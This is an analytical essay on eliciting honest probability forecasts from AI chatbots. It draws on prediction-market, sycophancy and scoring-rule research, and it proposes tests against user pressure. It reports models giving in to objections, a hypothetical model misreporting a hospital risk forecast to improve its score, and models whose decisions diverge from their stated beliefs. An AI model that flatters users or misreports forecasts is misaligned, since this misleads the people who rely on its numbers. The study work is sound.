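In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the combined forecast. If someone pushes the price too low, better-informed traders can profit by buying the cheap tickets, which pushes the price back up.

In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested whether traders trying to move the price would make a laboratory market less accurate. They gave some traders a reason to push the price up, but prices were no less accurate, because the other traders expected the bias and changed which offers they would accept. The experiment built on a 1988 design by Plott and Sunder. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) largely failed to replicate that study's main findings in a bigger experiment, though markets with a different mix of the original features did pool traders'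 information.

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a theoretical model in which prices can become more accurate on average when other traders are less certain what price a manipulator wants. The manipulator loses money to well-informed traders, so more people find it worthwhile to become well informed.

Later laboratory work was less favourable to markets. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presented evidence against the view that markets resist manipulation. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) studied the managers who rely on the prices. Managers who suspected manipulation underused the market's information and chose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated anything. Similarly, an importer who knows that a chatbot gives way under pressure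 might ignore a drop in its stated probability, even if a strike notice justified the drop.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports the largest field experiment. It used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with a virtual currency that they could convert into charitable donations. Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets that raised the price by 5 percentage points in a random third of the markets and lowered it by 5 points in another third, and they did nothing in the rest. The resulting 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

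Other traders had therefore undone less than half of the manipulation after two months. In markets with more traders than the median, they undid 33% of it in the first week, compared with 17% in smaller markets. On questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, they undid 47%, compared with 23% elsewhere, though that difference could be due to chance. In a follow-up with 110 markets in a currency convertible into dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of about $16. Traders again corrected part of the change, but some of it remained on all six days with complete data.

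These markets were small, averaging 27 traders at the time of the bet, and the price changes were too modest to look suspicious. The effects of a larger, cruder manipulation might not have lasted as long.

Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations suggest two reasons a false price can persist. Traders with limited money who dislike risk don't bet enough to correct it completely. Some may also treat the price as information and change their beliefs to match it, and if traders take their beliefs entirely from the price, nobody corrects it.

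A private chat lacks even this partial correction. When the importer's complaint lowers the chatbot's forecast from 80% to 55%, no informed trader sees the mistake or can profit from it. The lower number also stays in the conversation, where the model may treat it as information when it answers the next question.

Developers could have a second model act as a trader who can revise the first model's forecast. Chun and Shachter describe a market rule, devised by Hanson, that gives each forecaster the score of their report minus the score of the previous one. Suppose a complaint leads the first model to lower its forecast from 80% to 55%. If 80% is the right probability, the second model would earn a reward on average for changing it back. But developers would need the outcomes to calculate the reward, and the same complaint might sway the second model.

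### More samples and more models

Asking the model again and taking the median doesn't remove the effect of pressure when every prompt contains it. Suppose five runs without the importer's complaint give 78%, 80%, 80%, 81% and 83%, and five runs with it give 52%, 54%, 55%, 57% and 60%. The median falls from 80% to 55%, and more runs with the complaint would only confirm the 55%. The median can withstand corruption in fewer than half of the reports, and here the complaint has affected all of them.

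Averaging has the same limit. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* proves that the Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average Brier score of the individual runs. Averaging helps with errors that differ between runs, but if every run is 25 points too low, the average is also 25 points too low.

Using different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

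Combined forecasts are better when past forecasts determine each model's weight. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) collected forecasts from 15 models and fitted weights on 160 prediction-market questions. On 94 later questions, the weighted combination had a better Brier score than any single model, the mean or the median. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) put 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and looked in each group for a pair that could match the best forecaster without including it. With learned weights, it found such a pair in 11 groups. Adding more models didn't consistently improve the result.

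Nobody was trying to move the forecasts in these studies. Learned weights could make manipulation easier, because someone who knows which model has the most weight needs to influence only that one. If all the models read the same complaint and shift their forecasts in the same direction, weights fitted on forecasts made without such pressure offer no protection against that shift.

### A panel of varied prompts

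The median can protect a forecast only if most of the runs are not exposed to the same pressure. An operator can arrange this by changing the prompt from run to run. One prompt leaves out the user's opinion, another attributes it to someone else, and another presents the user as believing the opposite. Documents such as a strike notice stay in every prompt, so every run can still respond to them.

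The table shows how such a panel might treat two users, an importer and a customs officer, who both say the shipment will be late. The importer is guessing, and the figures in the importer's column are invented. The customs officer is right about such predictions 90% of the time, and the model follows Bayes' rule.

| Prompt | Importer who is guessing | Customs officer |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 55% | 31% |
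| Opinion removed | 80% | 80% |
| Opinion attributed to someone else | 72% | 31% |
| Opinion reversed | 90% | 97% |
| Median of the three edited prompts | 80% | 80% |
| Median of all four | 76% | 56% |
| Correct probability | 80% | 31% |

The panel works well for the importer. If a louder complaint lowered the first run's forecast to 20% and left the others unchanged, the median of all four would still be 76%, while their mean would fall from 74% to 66%.

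In the customs officer's case, the panel discards valuable knowledge. The median forecast from the edited prompts is 80%, as if the officer had said nothing, and including the original message recovers only about half of the correct change. The reversed prompt is especially harmful because the model also treats its testimony as evidence, though the officer never gave it.

The median of the three edited prompts is 80% in both columns because attributing the opinion to someone else lowers the forecast and reversing it raises the forecast, which leaves the run without the opinion in the middle. The panel therefore gives the same answer as that run alone but takes three times as many runs. The other two runs are more useful for diagnosis. Comparing the forecast under the user's opinion with the forecast under someone else's, as BASIL does, attributes 17 points of the importer's 25-point shift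 to sycophancy and none of the officer's shift.

Attributing an opinion to someone else does seem to reduce its influence. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) designed a test that puts a professor's opinion in the third person instead of the first and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that models are more sycophantic toward first-person opinions. But the choice of substitute matters. The frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed credible sources more readily than users, and they followed an unsupported claim least often when it came from a neutral third party. An editor who attributes the importer's guess to "an expert" would therefore give it more influence. Replacing the officer with "someone" would also be a mistake, because it removes the reason to give the officer's opinion weight.

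Telling the model that the user won't see its answer probably wouldn't help. When Shapira and colleagues said that only an independent grader would read the response, the user's false claim had about as much influence as before.

The tone of the conversation may matter more than who holds the opinion. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether a model would agree with users on either side of the same topic. On the topics where it was sycophantic, the model agreed 93% of the time when the prompt presented the user as a casual friend, but only 5% of the time when the framing was neutral. An operator could add a run with a calmer rewording of the user's message. In the customs officer's case, this would keep the information that the median discards. However, the experiment measured agreement, not stated probabilities.

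An operator who knows how reliable the user is could calculate the right update without a panel. Otherwise, the operator has to decide how much of the user's opinion to keep. For a public chatbot whose users mostly guess, it may be reasonable to use the median and accept that an expert's opinion will sometimes be lost. In a customs office, where most users know more about the shipments than the model does, using the median would make the forecasts worse.

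## Where the comparison with human forecasters fails

Methods for scoring and combining forecasts were designed for people. They assume that forecasters have a belief to report, answer while a payment is at stake, and want nothing except that payment. They also assume that forecasters can't influence the event they forecast and that they respond to the payment as the theory predicts. A chatbot in conversation can violate all five assumptions.

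### Is there a belief behind the number?

Elicitation theory assumes that a belief exists before anyone asks about it, so a report of it can be honest or dishonest. A model's stated probability might instead be text with no connection to anything else the model does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for a connection by asking models for a probability in one session and a decision about the same case in another.

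A stated probability should include everything the model knows about the outcome that affects its decisions, and those decisions should shift in a consistent direction as the probability rises. Suppose a model gives each of 300 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. In separate sessions, it diagnoses the disease in 100 of them and rules it out in the other 200. If 50 patients in the first group and 40 in the second have the disease, the 30% is perfectly calibrated. But the first group's risk is 50% and the second's is 20%, so the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

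Neither requirement depends on knowing the model's objective. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both if and only if its decisions could have come from a roughly rational agent who believed the stated probabilities.

They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. The models could diagnose a condition, rule it out or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained information about the patient's condition that the stated probability did not. The amount was usually small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the others. As the stated probability rose, decisions clearly shifted in a consistent direction in nine combinations and clearly failed to in only one.

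Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model holds a belief, and Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated deceiver could pass them. A model could also fail them without having a hidden belief. For example, a model that diagnosed disease in everyone who had a certain heart rhythm would fail if the rhythm predicted disease better than the model's stated probabilities did, even if the model had never estimated a risk.

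Measurements inside the model can help, but they have a similar weakness. Researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations which claims are true. Yamin and colleagues point out that the correct labels used in training add outside information, so the probe's output is hard to interpret as the model's own belief. Zhang and colleagues' network, which could detect when a model had probably abandoned a correct answer, has this problem. Kumaran and colleagues copied activations from one run to another and found that the model's stated confidence changed, which is better evidence that the model uses the information.

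A developer may not need to settle whether a model has beliefs, because training with the Brier score can produce a useful forecaster either way. But if the model has no beliefs, it is unclear what it would mean for pressure to make it misreport.

The two-session method offers a partial answer. After the importer complains and the model's forecast falls to 55%, a tester could repeat the complaint in another session and ask whether to buy the 3,000-euro backup, which is worth buying only if the chance is below 70%. If the model still advises against it, the complaint has changed the number but not the decision. The tester would also need to run both sessions without the complaint, because models often bet against their own stated probabilities even without pressure.

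### The reward ends before the conversation begins

Laboratory participants know, as they report a belief, that their payment depends on the report. A model is rewarded during training and brings only the resulting habits into a conversation. Incentive compatibility therefore describes which behaviour would earn the most reward in training, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will behave that way in kinds of conversation that training did not include.

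Suppose one in 1,000 training conversations contains an uninformative objection, and the model responds by lowering a correct probability of 80% to 55%. This worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0625 in that conversation, but by only about 0.00006 on average across all 1,000 conversations.

Tests on open models suggest that their responses to disagreement are habits of this kind. A forecaster who expected to be penalized for errors would give up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones. Yao and colleagues measured how certain models were of their correct answers to multiple-choice questions, then replied "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option. OLMo-2 7B changed all of the fifth of its answers that it was most certain of, and Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B changed nearly all of theirs. Only Qwen2.5-7B was much less likely to switch when it was certain, changing about a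 quarter of its most certain answers.

The position of the sentence also mattered, even though the information was the same in either position. When it came before the question, post-trained models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right, compared with 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer.

Post-training seems to create part of this habit. When a user objected without suggesting an alternative, the base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model changed its answer more often than its base model. But even the base models gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's, so some sensitivity to sources comes from the original training text. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, so models that reason before replying may behave differently.

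An operator could try to restore the incentive by describing it in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues told models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error. This changed the probabilities stated by GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as asking again did, and changed Llama 4 Scout's considerably more. The small effect on the first two is hard to interpret, because a model that was already reporting as well as it could would also change little.

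Habits can be enough if training includes the right situations, as it did when Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a model on both good and bad persuasion. But Yang and Yeung trained a model to weigh a source's reliability, and it did much worse when the prompt gave reliability as a frequency instead of a percentage. A paid forecaster would have the same reason to use the information in either format.

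### When approval counts too

A proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty once another reward depends on the report. Suppose a claim has probability *p*, the user's view is *u*, and developers penalize the model both for its Brier score and for disagreeing with the user. If disagreement has weight *w*, the expected penalty for stating *c* is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2+w(c-u)^2$$

Its slope is 2(*c* − *p*) + 2*w*(*c* − *u*), which is zero when

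$$c=\frac{p+wu}{1+w}$$

When a model is penalized for both inaccuracy and disagreement with the user, its best answer is a weighted average of the claim's true probability and the user's estimate. Suppose the claim has a 30% chance of being true, the user thinks 90%, and the disagreement penalty has a weight *w* of 0.25 relative to the Brier score. The model minimizes its total expected penalty by stating 42%. Moving from 30% to 42% adds 0.014 to the expected Brier score but reduces the weighted disagreement penalty by 0.032.

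Giving accuracy ten times as much weight lowers the report to 31.5%, but no finite weight lowers it to exactly 30%, because the Brier rule penalizes small misreports so weakly. Someone who knew both *u* and *w* could work backwards from 42% to 30%, but in a real model *w* would be unknown and would probably vary between conversations.

Developers rarely reward agreement explicitly, but they can end up rewarding it by training on human approval. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues measured how often this happens. For questions in which the user stated a false belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

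They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. Optimizing for approval therefore doesn't always increase sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any response that endorses a false claim. If the reward for such responses is too high by *d*, subtracting *d* means that a model that endorsed false claims 20% of the time before RLHF still does so 20% of the time afterward. The researchers did not test the correction in training. To use it, developers would need to know which claims are false and reliably detect when a response endorses them.

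They suggest reducing the problem at its source by having people rate only responses to prompts someone else wrote. A rater who wrote the prompt may believe a mistake in it and prefer a response that agrees. This suggestion is also untested.

### Warmth without a reward for agreement

Training a model's tone can change its answers, because the same model produces both. Using human approval to train tone and outcomes to train the stated probability may therefore not keep the two goals separate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on about 3,700 messages and replies from real conversations, after rewriting each reply to sound warmer while keeping its content.

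On factual and medical questions, the warmer models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than those of the original models. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12 points when the user expressed an emotion as well. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model did worse on one of them. A developer who checked only those tests would miss most of the increase in errors.

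To test whether fine-tuning itself raised error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Across tests, these models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Instructing the two models in a system prompt to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently.

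Nothing in the warmth training rewarded agreement with false claims. Warmth and agreement may often occur together in the writing that models learn from, so training for one could also strengthen the other. This explanation is plausible, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test it. They also measured answers, not stated probabilities. Their results still suggest that developers should recheck a well-calibrated model whenever they change its personality.

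### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

Economists face a similar problem when experts care what someone will do with their forecasts. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, give the example of a city that asks climate scientists how likely a flood is before deciding how much to spend on barriers. A scientist with ties to a construction company may exaggerate the risk.

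Suppose the city spends 10 million euros times the reported probability, and the scientist gains a tenth of a cent for every euro spent. Each percentage point added to the report therefore earns the scientist 100 euros. If the city also pays the scientist 50,000 euros times 1 minus the Brier score, the scientist earns the most by reporting a probability 10 points too high, and the city overspends by a million euros. Paying ten times as much reduces the exaggeration to one point.

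Wüthrich and colleagues prove that if the decision depends on the reports, no finite budget can remove this distortion for every possible set of beliefs and stakes. The guaranteed limit on the distortion is tighter when the budget is larger, the stakes are smaller, the decision responds less to the forecast, or there are more experts. They also describe a scheme that concentrates payments where the decision is most sensitive to the forecast. For the importer, that would mean rewarding accuracy most around 70%, where a small error can change the decision to buy the backup.

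Adding more experts helps when their total stake in the decision stays the same. If developers train a model to favour a certain decision, such as buying the company's insurance, every copy has the same stake in it. Ten copies then have ten times the stake of one, which cancels the benefit of adding more.

Bribes from outside are easier to deal with. If a construction company has to pay scientists to exaggerate, the city can reward honest reports enough that bribery would cost the company more than it would gain. A user who pressures a chatbot faces no comparable deterrent, because complaining takes almost no effort.

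### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring rules also assume that making a forecast doesn't affect the event. That is reasonable for a shipment, but not for a student who asks a chatbot how likely they are to pass an exam. Suppose encouragement helps, so that telling the student *c* gives them a chance of 0.5 + 0.3*c*. The expected Brier score is then

$$(0.5+0.3c)(1-c)^2+(0.5-0.3c)c^2=0.5-0.7c+0.4c^2$$

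This is lowest at *c* = 0.875, when the student's true chance is only about 76%. The table compares that report with some others:

| Stated probability | True chance after hearing it | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 0.250 |
| 71.4% | 71.4% | 0.204 |
| 87.5% | 76.3% | 0.194 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The model's forecast affects the student's chance. Only a forecast of 71.4% matches the chance that results from it, but even a forecast of 100% gets a better score, because exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable. Flattery also becomes partly true, since the student's chance rises from 71% to 77% if the model gives in to their confidence and forecasts 90%.

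In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after the forecaster announces it. They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes gives a better score to a forecast that is not a fixed point, and that under fairly mild assumptions a fixed point almost never earns the best score.

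They also limit the size of the error. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring report differs from the true chance by at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the report's distance from 50%. For the student, that limit is 0.3 × 0.375, or 11 points, exactly the gap between 87.5% and 76.3%. If announcing a forecast could shift a shipment's chances by no more than two points, the error could not exceed one point. This assumption therefore causes little error for most questions that users ask about the outside world.

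Some situations have several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once readers had reacted to it. The expected Brier score is the same at 10% and 90%, so it does not reward the AI for giving the forecast that makes a run less likely.

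For yes/no questions, developers can use a different scoring rule to bring the best report as close to a fixed point as they like. But that rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model might learn to forecast well around 67% and badly around 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Changing the training procedure works better. Developers can record what happened after each forecast and train the model to predict that outcome, without rewarding the model for influencing it. The student's model would start at 87.5%, learn to output 76.3%, 72.9% and 71.9% in turn, and settle at 71.4%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that procedures of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions.

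Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that models could learn to influence outcomes anyway, for instance if developers keep whichever model scores best after release. Some situations also have no fixed point. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%, and this care would reduce a certain patient's risk from 90% to 20%. A forecast above 70% triggers the care and is then too high, while a forecast of 70% or lower leaves the risk at 90% and is too low. A forecast of exactly 70% has the best expected Brier score, but the patient then doesn't get the extra care.

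The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that such forecasts can restore a correct answer, but that standard proper scoring rules still fail to elicit it. If the model honestly forecasts a 20% risk with care and 90% without, the hospital provides the care, and the model's expected Brier score is 0.16. If it falsely forecasts 95% with care, the hospital withholds the care. The model is then scored on its accurate 90% forecast, and its expected score improves to 0.09.

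Hudson proposes using two or more models and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. The hospital considers the most favourable forecast for each option. If one model gives a false forecast of 95% with care and the other gives its true estimate of 20%, the hospital provides the care, and the first model loses by 0.56. If both give the same false forecast, either can gain by switching to its true estimate. Making the patient's outcome more predictable no longer raises a model's reward, because it improves both models' scores equally.

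In a small simulation with eight possible actions, models trained without this competition became more accurate about the actions the user chose but less accurate overall, and the user's results stopped improving. Competing models avoided this. The theorems assume all the models have the same information, and Hudson has not yet tested the method on real data.

### Do people follow the incentives?

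Even when every other assumption holds, people may not do what earns them the most. Danz and colleagues therefore propose that an elicitation scheme should also be behaviourally incentive compatible, and they set two minimum conditions. First, telling people the incentives should make them more honest. Second, when people choose directly among the payoffs, without being asked about their beliefs, most should pick the one that is best in theory.

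The scheme they tested failed both. When participants saw the incentives in numbers, 41.5% of their reports differed from the probability the experimenters had given them. The share was 21.7% when the experimenters said only that honesty was the best strategy. A third group started without the numbers but learned about their chances of winning from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

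Several participants said they chose 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whatever happened. If the true probability is 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time when the likely event happens but only 36% of the time when it doesn't. With a calculator that combined these chances, reports were no longer biased toward 50%, though 32.5% of them were still false.

The effect was large enough to change a study's conclusion. When Danz and colleagues repeated Niederle and Vesterlund's experiment on competition without telling participants the numerical incentives, they confirmed that men were more overconfident than women. That difference disappeared when they told participants the numbers.

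Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, found much less misreporting. They had pairs of participants agree on answers in a chat, which showed the researchers what people believed and whether they were trying to exploit the payments. Under a version of the scheme that Danz and colleagues had tested, 97% of individuals correctly reported a 60% chance of drawing a red marble from a jar with 12 red marbles out of 20. When people misreported on harder questions, it was mostly because they were confused.

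Healy and Kagel also ran a version of the earlier comparison online and found the results sensitive to the interface. Healy and Kagel's participants typed a number, while Danz and colleagues' clicked on a slider. The participants, instructions and illustrations also differed, so it isn't clear which change mattered, and Healy and Kagel ask readers not to conclude that the original result failed to replicate.

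The most surprising result came from an improper scheme, under which anyone who believed 60% would earn the most by reporting 100%. On the marble question, 90% of individuals and all of the teams said 60% anyway. Many people apparently report honestly out of habit or a dislike of lying, even when it costs them money.

Developers can't count on the same protection. An hour in a laboratory barely changes how honest a participant is, but training changes the model itself. It makes any behavior that earns more reward more common, including the deliberate wrong answers in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

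Developers could adapt Danz and colleagues' approach by testing a trained model on questions where the prompt determines the correct probability. They could describe the jar of marbles, check that the model says 60%, then object without giving a reason and ask again. Any change in the probability would be an error, because the objection doesn't change the proportion of red marbles. They should also vary the format, such as by asking for odds instead of a percentage.
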